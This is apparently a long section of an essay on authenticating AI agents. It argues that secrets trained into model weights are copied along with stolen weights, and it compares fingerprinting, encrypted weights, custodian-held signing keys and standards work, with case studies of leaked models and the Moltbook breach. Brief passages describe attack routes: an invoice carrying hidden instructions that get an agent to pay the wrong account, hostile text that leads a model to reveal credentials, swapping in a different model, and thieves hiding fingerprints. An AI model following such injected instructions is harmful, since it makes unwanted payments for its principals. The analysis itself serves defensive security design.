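Sun and colleagues' method survives because it does not depend on rare prompts. They trained the model to end its answers to maths questions with sentences that followed a private set of structures but could vary in wording. To check a model, they ask it 100 ordinary maths questions, and it passes if more than 22 answers fit those structures. The original model scored 98. A new model trained on 1,000 of its answers, only 50 of them about maths, scored 57, while one trained on no maths answers did not pass.

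Some natural quirks spread in the same way. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a Llama-2 model that matched a Mistral model's fingerprint on 31% of the test before training on the Mistral model's answers and on 88% afterward. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes an attempt to cause this deliberately by adjusting a teacher model's answers so that models trained on them carry a detectable mark.

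A fingerprint that spreads to models trained on the original model's answers helps an owner detect that training. It is less useful for verifying that an agent runs on the original weights, because a model that has only learned from the answers may also pass the test. Planted pairs are better for verification, since the distilled models in Sun and colleagues' experiments never acquired them.

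## What copying the weights does to the secret

A model trained only on another model's answers usually lacks its planted pairs, but a copy of the weights file always has them. The argument against using such a secret as a password for agents has four steps:

1. A copy of the weights gives the same replies as the original.
2. The verifier sees only the replies.
3. So anyone who runs the copy passes the test, without ever finding out what the secret is.
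4. To withdraw the secret, the owner has to retrain every legitimate copy and inform every verifier.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same file can give different answers to the same question. But a copy has the same probabilities, so if the original gives a planted reply 99% of the time, the copy does too. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) compared very small networks that calculate in whole numbers and have weights computed from a private key. The difference between two networks with the same key stayed at zero, while networks with different keys diverged.

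The second step holds for agents that only exchange messages. A verifier could also check an agent's network address or ask for a signature from the machine it runs on. But then it would be using the address or signature, rather than the planted secret, to tell the owner's copy from the thief's.

The third step makes most ways of protecting the secret useless. Using each planted pair only once protects against eavesdroppers, who learn one pair at a time, but someone who copies the file gets all 24,576 pairs at once. Training the model to resist questioning doesn't help, because the thief doesn't need to question it. Teaching the model a secret rule for calculating a new reply to every challenge would make old recordings useless, but the stolen copy would apply the same rule.

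Withdrawing the secret is slow. If 1,000 customers each need a new 140-gigabyte file, sending all of them over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about 13 days. The owner could send only the changes to the weights, which may be much smaller, but customers who have fine-tuned their copies would have to check that the changes still work. Until every member has the new secret, each verifier must either reject members that haven't received it or keep accepting the old secret, which the thief can still use.

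The verifier may also be a model that has learned which replies to expect. Anyone who copies its weights then has those replies too, or can at least test guesses on the copy. NIST's limit of 100 wrong attempts can't be enforced on a copy that a thief runs privately. At ten guesses a second, trying every six-digit code would take about 28 hours. A long random reply would be hard to guess, but the thief might still extract it from the weights another way.

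### Code lifting

Cryptographers faced this problem long before language models. A film service, for example, wants its app to decrypt films on a customer's device without letting the customer extract and share the key. White-box cryptography, which began in 2002, tries to hide keys in software that runs on a machine the attacker fully controls.

Hiding the key has proved very hard. Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography*, describe competitions in 2017 and 2019 in which designers submitted programs with hidden keys for AES, a standard encryption method. Attackers extracted the key from every program, though for three of the 2019 entries they succeeded only in the weeks after the competition closed. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *WBSLT*, reviewed 11 published designs for AES and similar ciphers and found attackers had broken them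 all soon after publication. They propose a new design that, by their analysis, resists the known attacks.

Alpirez Bock and colleagues point out that even if the key is perfectly hidden, a customer can copy the whole decryption program, key included, and give the copy to someone else. This is called code lifting, and Shi and colleagues describe the copied program as a "larger effective key". Payment apps have the same weakness, since malware on a phone could copy the entire app and run it on a thief's phone.

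Better hiding can't stop a stolen copy from working, because it conceals how a program works without changing what the program does. Virtual black-box obfuscation, the strongest form cryptographers have defined, would reveal nothing about a program beyond its outputs. A copy of the obfuscated program would still give those outputs, which are all a thief needs. Likewise, a planted pair that no researcher could find in the weights would still work in a stolen copy.

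Hiding the secret does make it less convenient to use. Someone who extracts a planted pair can send it in a text message and write it into another model's prompt, while someone who has only copied the file must store a large model and pay for the hardware to run it. White-box designers exploit this through incompressibility, making a program very large and unable to work if shortened. Large models are awkward to move, but they can be compressed. Rounding 70 billion weights from two bytes to four bits shrinks the file from 140 gigabytes to 35, which the same one-gigabit line can transfer in under five minutes. Rounding may also destroy the planted pairs, so an impostor would be better off with the full file.

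### Why ordinary files can always be copied

A computer has to read a model's weights to run it, and it can copy anything it can read. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) gives this as the reason makers of software and music CDs have had such trouble preventing copying. A program could check which machine it is on, but *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022) notes that a pirate could in principle duplicate the whole computer, including its memory and processor.

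Unlike model weights, an unknown quantum state can't be duplicated, and reading it generally disturbs it. In quantum copy-protection, the seller encodes a program in a quantum state that the buyer can use any number of times. The aim is to stop a pirate from turning that state into two that both work.

Quantum copy-protection can't protect every program. If a program multiplies its input by a secret number, a pirate can enter 1, read the number from the output and write a new program that does the same thing. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) explains that no scheme can protect functions that a user can learn from their outputs. It also cites a proof, based on standard assumptions, that no single scheme can protect all the remaining programs.

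A planted pair is a better candidate for protection. It resembles a password check, which is an example of a point function, a program that accepts one input and rejects all others. Trying inputs at random is very unlikely to reveal the right one. The model's ordinary abilities would be harder to protect, because distillation already reproduces many of them from the model's answers alone.

The theory has advanced quickly. In 2022, *Uncloneable Cryptography* reported no known construction for any class of programs without an idealised component. Behera, Cakan and Goyal (2026), in *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States*, now have one for point functions and several broader classes. Earlier results for general programs mostly assumed that two pirates who had tried to split one program would each face a separately chosen test. The new proof covers the case in which both face the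 same test. The paper's example is a television company that broadcasts the same encrypted programme to everyone. Two impostors who received the same planted prompt would be in a similar position.

Quantum copy-protection doesn't protect today's models, which are ordinary files on ordinary chips. The constructions also rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs. In 2020, Alpirez Bock and colleagues described the known versions of this method as tremendously inefficient. Copy-protection prevents duplication, but a thief could still take the quantum state and use it. The owner would then no longer have it and would notice, as with a stolen door key.

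*New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (Aaronson, Liu and colleagues, 2020) offers a weaker guarantee called copy detection, which allows copying but ensures that it can be discovered. The scheme combines a watermarked program with quantum money, a kind of token that anyone can check but only the issuer can make. The protection comes from the token, since the program is still easy to copy.

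### A different secret in each copy

An owner who can't prevent copying can at least limit the damage by training a different secret into each copy. Suppose a company has 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking on any given day. Over 100 days that makes 100,000 chances to leak, so the company should expect about one leak. The probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

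If all the copies share one secret, a single leak lets an impostor pose as any of them. The chance of such a leak reaches 50% after about 69 days and 97% after a year. With separate secrets, a leak is just as likely, but the impostor can pose only as the copy that leaked. After 100 days, there is a 63% chance that a shared secret has leaked and exposed all 1,000 copies, so an impostor could pose as 632 copies on average, compared with one if the secrets are separate.

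This calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but copies in the same data centre could all leak in one break-in. The table keeps each copy's risk of leaking the same and changes only how many leak together.

| How copies leak | Chance of any leak in 100 days | Average number exposed, shared secret | Average number exposed, separate secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 632 | 1 |
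| In ten groups of 100 | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| All at once | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

Giving each copy of the weights its own secret helps most when the copies leak independently. If they all leak together or not at all, separate secrets make no difference, because a thief who gets one secret gets them all.

A shared weakness is more likely to add to the individual risks than to replace them. Giving each copy its own secret creates a shared weakness, because somebody has to keep a list of which secret belongs to which copy. If that list has a 1% chance of being stolen in the 100 days, the average number of exposed copies rises from one to about 11. The list is kept outside the weights, and the scheme works only as long as whoever keeps the list protects it.

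Separate secrets also make it easier to revoke one that leaks. The owner can retrain that copy and tell verifiers to stop accepting its old secret, while the other 999 copies keep using theirs. But until the owner discovers the leak, the thief can do whatever that copy had authority to do, such as paying invoices.

Suzuki goes furthest in giving each agent its own secret. Each agent's weights are calculated from its private key, and the agent must use that key to sign every step it records on a public blockchain. Someone who copied only the weights could not sign, because deriving the key from the weights is impractical. But someone who stole the key could recreate the weights and sign as well, so Suzuki lists custody of the key among the design's assumptions.

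This method would not work for a language model. Suzuki's networks have 416 weights, which are in effect random numbers generated from the key and never trained. A language model gets its abilities from training, which changes the weights in ways that no key determines.

### Encrypted weights and special hardware

Another response is to make the stolen file useless. The simplest version puts a check around the model, so that it runs only when the user presents a permission signed by the owner. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, show why this fails. Whoever has the weights can find the line of code that makes the check and delete it. They compare several ways of making the check harder to remove:

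| Method | Effect on speed | What a thief with the file still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble the check into the model's calculations | Negligible | Nothing, after finding and removing the check |
| Decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware | Moderate | The key that decrypts the weights |
| Keep the weights encrypted even during the calculation | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | The owner's decryption key |

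The last method, fully homomorphic encryption, gives the strongest guarantee because the weights and the answer stay encrypted on the machine running the model. But a reply that normally takes two seconds would take between half an hour and two days.

Protected hardware is more practical. Cheng and colleagues considered it unavailable for large models because commercial graphics chips did not yet support it. NVIDIA now offers it on its Blackwell chips, up to eight at a time, and reports up to 98% of normal speed. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip proves its identity with a private signing key that the manufacturer fused into it and that no software can read. According to NVIDIA, a separate key service checks this proof before releasing the decryption key into protected memory. Someone who copies only the encrypted file from the disk therefore cannot use the weights.

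White-box cryptography has a similar idea called hardware-binding, where a program works only on its intended device. *White-box Cryptography with Device Binding* describes two methods. The program can check a signature from a trusted component, or it can work only on inputs that the device's secure hardware has encoded. The second seems safer, because an attacker might remove a signature check but would still need the hardware to encode the inputs.

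Alpirez Bock and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer hardware. They constructed an encryption scheme that is secure in ordinary use, but an attacker can extract the key from any software-only version. Hardware-binding can make the same scheme secure. They designed the scheme to make this point, so it doesn't show that common ciphers have the same flaw. Shi and colleagues leave hardware-binding out of their design because it requires changes to the device, and white-box cryptography was meant to work in software alone.

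An owner could instead train the model to give the secret reply only after a passphrase. Alpirez Bock and colleagues discuss a similar idea, a program that runs only when its user supplies a password. A thief with just the file would fail the test at first. But an attacker who controls the machine can record the passphrase when the rightful user enters it and use it with the copy.

The methods that work all depend on a key kept outside the weights, either in a chip, with a key service or with the owner. Such a key makes the planted secret largely unnecessary for recognition. If a chip holds a private key that nobody can copy, a verifier can ask for a signature made with that key instead.

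Protecting the file also doesn't stop an intruder with access to the running model from forwarding a verifier's challenges to it. The owner can end this by cutting off the intruder's access, but can't do the same to someone who has copied readable weights.

### Keeping the weights secret

The simplest objection to this argument is that it applies only if someone copies the weights. The objection is partly right, because a developer that keeps its model on its own servers has far fewer places to guard than one that sends the file to customers. But this protection again comes from outside the weights, from locks, access controls and trustworthy staff, and it isn't available for models whose weights anyone may download.

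Meta quickly lost control of the weights of its first LLaMA models. In 2023, it was giving them to people who applied through an online form. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* reported that a user of the message board 4chan then posted a link for downloading two of the models, the larger with 65 billion weights. If the models had contained a recognition secret, everyone who downloaded them could have passed as a member.

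In early 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan, and users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this. According to VentureBeat, he said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a watermarked version of an old model, with its weights rounded to save space. The Decoder reported that Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2.

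A customer, not the developer, therefore lost control of the file. An owner that distributes weights depends on the staff of every company that receives them, and the 1 in 100,000 daily risk in the earlier example may be too low for copies shared as freely as Mensch said this one was.

Miqu is weaker evidence that watermarks catch leakers. Mensch mentioned the watermark and identified the source, but did not say that Mistral used the watermark to find them. Mistral had given early versions to only a few customers, so it might have found the employee by asking those customers.

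OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) describes a 2026 theft in which hackers took 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to publish them. Mistral said its core systems were unaffected, and the report does not mention weights. Even if no weights are taken, such a theft could expose a planted secret, because the examples used for fine-tuning contain every prompt and reply in plain text. An owner therefore has to guard those examples as carefully as the weights.

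In the other incident, Fortune (2026) reported that a group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It had limited the model to about 40 companies, but a security executive told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. No one reported that the weights had been copied, but the group could have forwarded challenges to the model for as long as it had access.

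### Tracing stolen weights

Copying a model's weights also copies any secret planted in them. This makes the secret useless as a password, because an impostor with a copy can pass the verifier's test. It also makes the secret useful for tracing theft. If a thief sells access to a stolen model, the owner can test it for the planted replies, which the copy will still give unless the thief takes steps to prevent them.

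Hiding the secret well also matters more here, because a thief who wants to avoid detection has to find the planted pairs, alter the model to remove them without knowing what they are, or block the telltale replies. Hiding it doesn't hinder an impostor, who can use the secret without finding it. Many fingerprints fail against a determined thief, as Nasery, Contente and colleagues showed in experiments with hostile hosts. But each of these steps takes some effort, and a careless thief may skip them.

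Cheng and colleagues add a financial penalty to undercover licence checks like those that Oh and colleagues propose. A company that hosts a model puts down a deposit, which it loses if it answers a planted prompt without the owner's permission. If the company answers a fraction α of requests without permission, its chance of escaping detection in n tests is (1 − α)ⁿ. A company that cheats on 10% of requests would have a 1% chance of escaping detection in 44 tests. The formula holds only if the company can't recognise the planted prompts and the model always gives the planted reply.

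Planting different pairs in each customer's copy has a counterpart in cryptography. *The Blob* (2020) describes giving everyone who needs a key a program that contains it, with a different watermark in each copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. This works less well if someone can shrink the program, because shrinking it is likely to destroy the watermark. Leaked models may also reach the public in a smaller form, as Miqu did with its rounded weights.

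When a thief publishes the file, the owner can download it and compare its weights with the original's. Liu and colleagues describe a method that computes statistics from each layer's attention weights, which control how a model relates words to one another, and checks whether those statistics correlate between two models. A thief can interfere with such comparisons by reordering the weights, and the comparisons usually fail on a model that has only learned from the original's answers. They can show which model the file came from, but not who leaked it if all the customers received identical weights.

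*EverTracer* (2025) avoids secret prompts that a host could filter. The owner trains the model to memorise certain texts, then checks for signs of that memorisation in the probabilities a suspect model assigns to words. The method withstood a range of attempts to remove or hide these signs, but it needs the probabilities, and many services return only text. Extending the method to those services remains an open problem.

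A mark identifies which copy leaked but not who leaked it. The customer may have leaked the file, or an employee or a hacker may have taken it. The owner, which made the marked copy, could also leak it to blame the customer. Nasery and colleagues mention research on owners who falsely claim somebody else's model. A false claimant could question the model, write down its unusual answers and present them as planted pairs. Real owners could make this harder by publishing a hash of their pairs before releasing the model, to show later that they had chosen them in advance.

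## Keys held outside the model by a custodian

When a custodian holds an agent's private key, a thief can copy the model's weights without getting the key. The agent doesn't have the key either, so it has to ask the custodian for each signature, and the custodian can refuse.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Before the first payment, the custodian generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The company registers the public key with its bank and tells the bank that the agent may pay up to $5,000 at a time until the end of the year.

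1. The agent asks the bank to pay a supplier $4,000.
2. The bank replies with a random number as a challenge.
3. The agent passes the challenge and the payment details to the custodian.
4. The custodian checks that the request comes from the approved program on the company's own machine.
5. The custodian signs the challenge together with the bank's name, the supplier's name and the amount, and records the request in a log.
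6. The agent sends the signature to the bank.
7. The bank uses the public key to check that the signature fits this challenge and this payment.
8. The bank checks that the key is not on its list of revoked keys and that the payment is within the agent's limits.

Because the signature covers the supplier and the amount, nobody can change either of them on the way to the bank.

The language model takes no part in the signing. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model and carries out the actions the model selects. This program contacts the custodian. Under the proposal, the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because hostile text could cause it to use or reveal them.

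*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a similar final check by a program on a blockchain. The program allows an action only if the agent has a recorded owner who has granted permission for that action, and the permission has not expired or been revoked.

### The same payment with stolen weights

Suppose a thief copies the weights and runs them on a rented machine. The copy can write a convincing payment request, and the bank sends a challenge as before. The thief fails at step 4 because the custodian does not recognise the rented machine and refuses to sign. If the custodian is a chip inside the company's machine, the thief can't even send it the challenge.

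The thief could skip the custodian and send the bank something else, but the bank's own checks should catch it:

| What the thief sends | What the bank finds |
|---|---|
| A signature recorded during an earlier payment | It fits an old challenge |
| An invented signature | It does not fit the company's public key |
| A signature from the thief's own key, under the agent's name | It does not fit the company's public key |
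| A signature from the thief's own key, under the thief's name | It is valid, but gives no access to the company's account |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* gives a proof that covers the attempts that used invented signatures and the thief's own key. The proof assumes that forging a signature is impractical and that no two agents share an identifier. It allows for attackers who can copy models at almost no cost, and the paper concludes that cloning a model does not by itself give anyone another agent's key.

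The proof applies only to attackers who don't have the private key. It does not show that the key will stay private, and the paper excludes protected hardware from its scope. In practice, the safety of the agent's identity therefore depends on how well the custodian guards the key and chooses whom to sign for.

### Three kinds of custodian

A cloud key service keeps the key on its own machines, receives challenges over the network and returns signatures. The company can block an agent centrally and see all its requests in one log. The hard part is identifying the caller. If the agent logs in with a password stored on its disk, a thief who copies the disk can request signatures from anywhere.

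Kasselman and colleagues avoid stored passwords by having the system that runs the agent issue it a short-lived credential. The system first gathers evidence about the program, the machine and how both are configured, then issues the credential if the evidence satisfies the company's rules. Existing systems built on SPIFFE, a widely used standard for identifying programs, already do this. The agent can present the credential to the key service, but a copy of the weights on a rented machine would not receive a credential.

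A security chip keeps the key inside the agent's own machine. NIST considers a key non-exportable only if the device generates, stores and uses it in protected hardware that software can't read, and the main processor can't reprogram the chip to release it. NIST requires non-exportable keys at its highest level of assurance.

A chip of this kind stops malware from copying the key, but it may still sign whatever the malware sends it. For human users, NIST addresses this with "authentication intent", which requires the user to do something for each login, such as press a button on the device. When an agent pays invoices overnight, no user is present to do this.

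A protected processor area, or trusted execution environment, can be more selective. It isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. The processor calculates a hash of the program as it loads, and the key is available only if that hash is on an approved list. An altered program has a different hash, so it can't get signatures. The owner can include the model's weights in the hash, so that a retrained model can't get signatures either. But every legitimate update changes the hash, so the owner has to approve each new version and remove the old ones from the list.

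An owner can combine these methods, for example with a cloud service that signs only for agents in a protected area. The service then has good evidence of what is calling it, and the owner can still block an agent centrally.

### Custody matters more than location

Keeping a key outside the weights does not protect it if a thief can copy it as easily as the weights. If the key is in a file in the same folder as the weights, anyone who copies the folder gets both and can sign from anywhere. Copying the disk that holds the weights does not copy a key stored in a security chip, even if the chip is only a few centimetres from the disk.

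NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article about agent identity, warns that people often leave keys and access tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Many also share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent took an action.

Some systems also copy keys by design. A passkey is a private key that people use instead of a password to log in to a website. Many passkeys sync between devices, which NIST describes as cloning the key. One device sends an encrypted copy to a cloud service, the user's other devices download it, and each device signs with its own copy.

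A synced passkey still protects against replayed signatures and fake websites. But like a planted secret, it works equally well from every copy, and the signature does not show which device made it. A cloud key service also keeps the key away from the agent, but it does the signing itself instead of distributing copies.

NIST accepts synced keys at its middle level of assurance if the cloud service encrypts them and protects access with a strong login. It does not accept them at the highest level, because a key that can sync is exportable. It also notes that some services let users share keys, and that someone who abuses a service's account recovery process may gain access to the keys.

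A website can check two flags that show whether a passkey can sync and whether it has synced. NIST allows verifiers to restrict keys based on these flags, so a bank could refuse any agent key that can sync. NIST advises government agencies not to reject members of the public over synced keys, because doing so could make services harder to use.

Synced passkeys are also harder to revoke. Each website has a different key for the same user, and there is no central list for revoking them all. If an agent's passkeys for 40 suppliers were stolen, its owner would have to get each one removed. NIST suggests logging in to many services through one central account, which leaves fewer keys to revoke.

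NIST wrote these guidelines for people, so some of the rules need adapting for agents. The test for whether a key is exportable needs no change, because it depends on the hardware, not on who uses it.

### The Moltbook leak

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's entire database. The database contained 1.5 million agents' API keys, which are fixed strings that a program sends with its requests and that work like passwords. Anyone who read an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent, without access to any model's weights.

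The cause was that nobody had set up access rules to limit what visitors could do with the key for connecting to the site's database. The key was in the site's web pages, which is normal for the database software Moltbook used.

Moltbook was the verifier, and it held every agent's secret in readable form. If it had used signatures and stored only public keys, reading them would not have let anyone pose as an agent. But visitors could also change the database, so an attacker might have replaced an agent's public key with their own and signed as that agent.

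Moltbook needed several attempts to secure the database. Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook secured the table with the agents' keys at 23:29. An hour later, the researchers found that they could still edit other people's posts. Moltbook blocked that too, but the researchers then found more exposed tables. Moltbook secured the last of them at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

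Those repairs could not protect keys that somebody had already copied. Wiz deleted the data it had seen, but another researcher had found the same flaw independently, so others may have found it too. According to VKTR, Moltbook went offline during the repair and reset every agent's API key, which made any copied keys useless.

The reset did not secure the OpenAI API keys that some agents had sent each other in private messages, which were also exposed. Moltbook could not cancel those keys, so their owners needed to replace them at OpenAI. The database had also revealed the tokens that people used to claim ownership of their agents. A site in this position needs other evidence of who owns an agent before it issues a new key, or it may give the key to a thief.

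### Stolen access tokens

After checking a signature, a server often issues an access token for the agent's later requests. A thief who steals the token can use it without the weights or the private key, and the custodian never receives a request that it could refuse.

Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who finds a token in a log or crash report and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. NIST states that the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens has caused many serious security incidents.

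Servers can limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly or requiring a signature with each use. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several programs inside one service. Each token is valid for one transaction with fixed details. A thief who stole the token for the $4,000 invoice could not use it for a different amount.

### Intruders, altered models and breached custodians

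An intruder who controls the company's approved machine has a better chance of getting past the custodian than someone who has only copied the weights, because the request comes from the right machine. If the intruder works through the approved program, a protected processor area won't detect the intrusion either. The unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly got in through a supplier's systems, and an intruder might reach a custodian in a similar way.

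The intruder may not need to break in. An invoice could contain hidden instructions to pay a different account. If the model follows them, the program, the weights and the key are all genuine, and the bank receives a valid signature for a payment the company never wanted.

Somebody could also replace the model without changing the program or the key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes detecting this by monitoring the agent's behaviour. In its example, an agent's response time averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the system raises an alarm if the response time differs from that average by more than 45 milliseconds, or three standard deviations. This would detect a replacement that is 80 milliseconds slower, but not one that is only 30 milliseconds slower.

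Monitoring more kinds of behaviour would make a replacement harder to hide, but would probably also cause more false alarms. The figures are illustrative, and the paper did not test the method on real agents, so it is unclear how many replacements monitoring would catch. Checking a hash of the weights is more reliable, but the owner can do this only where the weights run. Many agents use a model on another company's servers, and a protected area on the agent's own machine can't measure those weights.

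Since the custodian can't detect every misuse, it helps to limit what a signature can do. The bank in the example refuses any payment above $5,000, and the custodian could also limit the number of signatures per day. The bank could require a person to approve larger payments. Kasselman and colleagues describe a way to send the request to the user's phone, so that the agent can't approve it on the user's behalf. They don't consider a confirmation in the agent's own window sufficient.

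NIST warns that people who constantly have to approve requests start to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this by sending a person repeated login requests until the person accepts one. A company should therefore save human approval for unusual or expensive actions.

The most damaging failure is a breach of the custodian. A custodian that holds keys for 1,000 agents is a shared weakness, like the list of secrets in the earlier leak calculation. The damage depends on whether the intruder can copy the keys. If the keys are stored in hardware that prevents copying, the intruder can request signatures only until the company cuts off access, and the company then has to review everything signed during the breach. If the intruder could have copied the keys, the company has to replace all 1,000.

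### Revoking and replacing a key

To replace a key, the custodian generates a new pair and the company registers the new public key with the bank, which revokes the old one. The model's weights stay the same. The slow part is getting every verifier to make the change, because sending the keys takes very little time. A public key takes up about 300 bytes, so a one-gigabit-per-second line can send 1,000 of them in less than a hundredth of a second. Sending 1,000 copies of a 140-gigabyte model over the same line would take about 13 days.

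A revocation also has to arrive before the thief's request goes through. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* deals with this by delaying large trades. In its example, any trade above $10,000 waits for 64 blocks of the blockchain, or about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks, or four minutes, to become final. An owner who sees a suspicious trade therefore has almost nine minutes to issue a revocation, but honest trades of that size have to wait too.

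Kasselman and colleagues point out that short-lived credentials reduce the need for revocation. If a credential lasts an hour, a stolen copy stops working within the hour even if nobody notices the theft. Short lifetimes help less against an intruder who stays on the approved machine and can keep obtaining new credentials. But the system checks the machine again at each renewal, so it has another chance to detect the intruder.

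An hour may still be too long when an agent can spend money. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online identity, has a specification called the Shared Signals Framework that lets services warn each other, for example when one has ended a session or suspects a replayed token. Kasselman and colleagues' proposal requires services that receive such a warning to stop relying on any earlier approval that is no longer valid.

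### Agent-identity standards in 2026

Most of the technical parts already exist, but standards bodies are still working out how to apply them to agents. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft proposal for a possible project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST invited comments on questions including what new problems agents create, which standards companies already use, and how to limit the harm from hostile text (NIST, 2026).

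*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), the centre has released a summary of the comments, is still collecting feedback, and has not yet decided whether to build a demonstration or publish something else. NIST has therefore given general advice about agents, but no requirements like those it has for people.

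The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a more detailed proposal. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, wrote it to show how existing standards can identify agents without any new protocol. They call fixed API keys, the kind Moltbook used, an "antipattern". By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. The proposal is still a work in progress and is not yet binding.

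The OpenID Foundation publishes several of the parts, including the Shared Signals Framework and the method for sending approval requests to a user's phone. Its AuthZEN specification gives programs a common way to query a separate service about whether to allow an action.

Companies can already use many of these standards for their own agents. Agents that belong to members of the public are harder to manage, because a website does not control how they identify themselves. If someone gives an agent their password, the website may be unable to tell the agent from the person. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of finding ways to give agents login keys linked to their users.

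### Does custody only move the problem?

A sceptic could argue that a custodian only moves the secret. The company still has something a thief wants, and now has to guard the custodian as well as the model.

The argument is right about a key file that anyone with access to the machine can copy. Moving a planted secret into such a file makes the secret easier to replace but hardly any harder to steal. The argument is much weaker when a custodian holds the key and never releases it. A thief can use a copied secret anywhere for as long as verifiers accept it, but an intruder who depends on a custodian has to request each signature, leaves a record every time, and can no longer sign once the company cuts off access.

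Suppose the custodian signs at most 20 payments a day, each for up to $5,000. An intruder who goes unnoticed for three days can take up to $300,000. If the intruder had copied the key, the custodian's daily limit would not apply. The bank would still refuse any single payment above $5,000, but it would accept any number of payments up to that amount until the account ran out of money or the company revoked the key.

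The custodian also has to know whom to sign for, which can lead to a chain of secrets, each one protecting the next. The chain usually ends in a chip or in a cloud company's own systems. The owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer or the cloud company, but this may be easier to justify than trusting everyone who has ever had access to the weights.

### What a key does not identify

Another objection, which is correct, is that a key identifies an account, not the model behind it or what that model is trying to do. Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents each. Gal Nagli of Wiz said the site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or a person with a script (Fortune, 2026). Private keys would not have changed this, because a script can use one too.

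*Who is the 'I' in AI?* acknowledges that a key can authenticate an agent without proving which model it runs, so it also requires owners to register a hash of the weights. But the owner keeps the weights private after registration, so outsiders can't recalculate the hash to check that the agent still uses them. They have to rely on the agent's behaviour, which has the limits described above.

How much this matters depends on what the verifier has to decide. A bank mainly needs to know whose money an agent may spend and who is responsible if something goes wrong, so the account is the right thing to identify. In the same paper, signed records link each agent to an owner, which makes it harder for the owner to deny responsibility later. The records can't force the owner to pay for damage, though, except from money deposited in advance.

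An orchestrator choosing a subagent to run a risky program needs to know how that subagent is likely to behave. A valid signature identifies the requesting account, and the orchestrator can look up that account's past conduct. But the owner may have changed the model since then, and even the same model may behave differently on a new task. Planted pairs could add some evidence about which model the subagent runs, but not about its intentions.

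## Where the comparison between birds and AI agents holds

A fairy-wren chick stores its mother's note in its brain, much as a model stores a planted secret in its weights. The wren's password is safer because nobody can copy a chick together with what it has learned, while anyone who can read a weights file can copy a model and its secret in minutes. The model's secret is therefore weaker because the model is easy to copy, not because the secret is stored inside it.

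A secret's safety therefore depends mainly on whether copying its holder also copies the secret. The wren's note is safe from copying even though it is inside the chick, but a key file stored outside the model, in the same folder as the weights, can be copied along with them.

### Four recognition secrets compared

An operator can train a secret into an agent's weights, tell it to one instance after deployment, or leave a key with a custodian. The table compares these three methods with the wren's note.

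| | Wren's note | Secret in the weights | Secret told to one instance | Custodian's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How members get it | Each brood hears it in the egg | Every copy of the file contains it | The operator adds it to that instance's prompt or memory | The custodian keeps it and signs for them |
| How an impostor can get or use it | Hear it and reproduce it, or vary a call until the parents bring food | Copy the file | Read the prompt or memory, or persuade the instance to reveal it | Break into the custodian, or trick it into signing |
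| What it identifies | One nest | A model and its copies | One instance, and any copy that includes its memory | The account the custodian signs for |
| How to revoke it | No known way, but the brood soon stops needing it | Retrain and replace every copy | Edit the text and tell the verifiers | Register a new public key and revoke the old one |

A secret in the weights works more like an inherited cue than like the wren's note, although the model and the chick both learned theirs. Every copy of a model has the secret from the start, as cowbirds have their chatter, whereas a wren has to teach her note to every brood. The developer can replace the secret within weeks, which no species can do with an inherited cue. But a thief who copies the weights gets the secret itself, while a brood parasite has to evolve an imitation of an inherited cue.

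The closest match to the wren's note is a secret that the operator gives to one existing instance, and that other instances of the same model don't have. A cuckoo embryo in the wren's nest may also learn the note, just as any program that can read the instance's memory file may obtain the secret.

The custodian's key has no close equivalent among the animals described so far. In an equivalent arrangement, another bird would keep a chick's password note and call on the chick's behalf whenever a parent arrived with food.

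### Copying a chick and copying a model

Suppose a laboratory clones a wren chick after it hatches, using only its DNA. The clone never hears the mother's calls while in the egg, so it hatches without having learned her note. If someone put the clone in her nest, she would probably treat its begging like that of another wren's chick.

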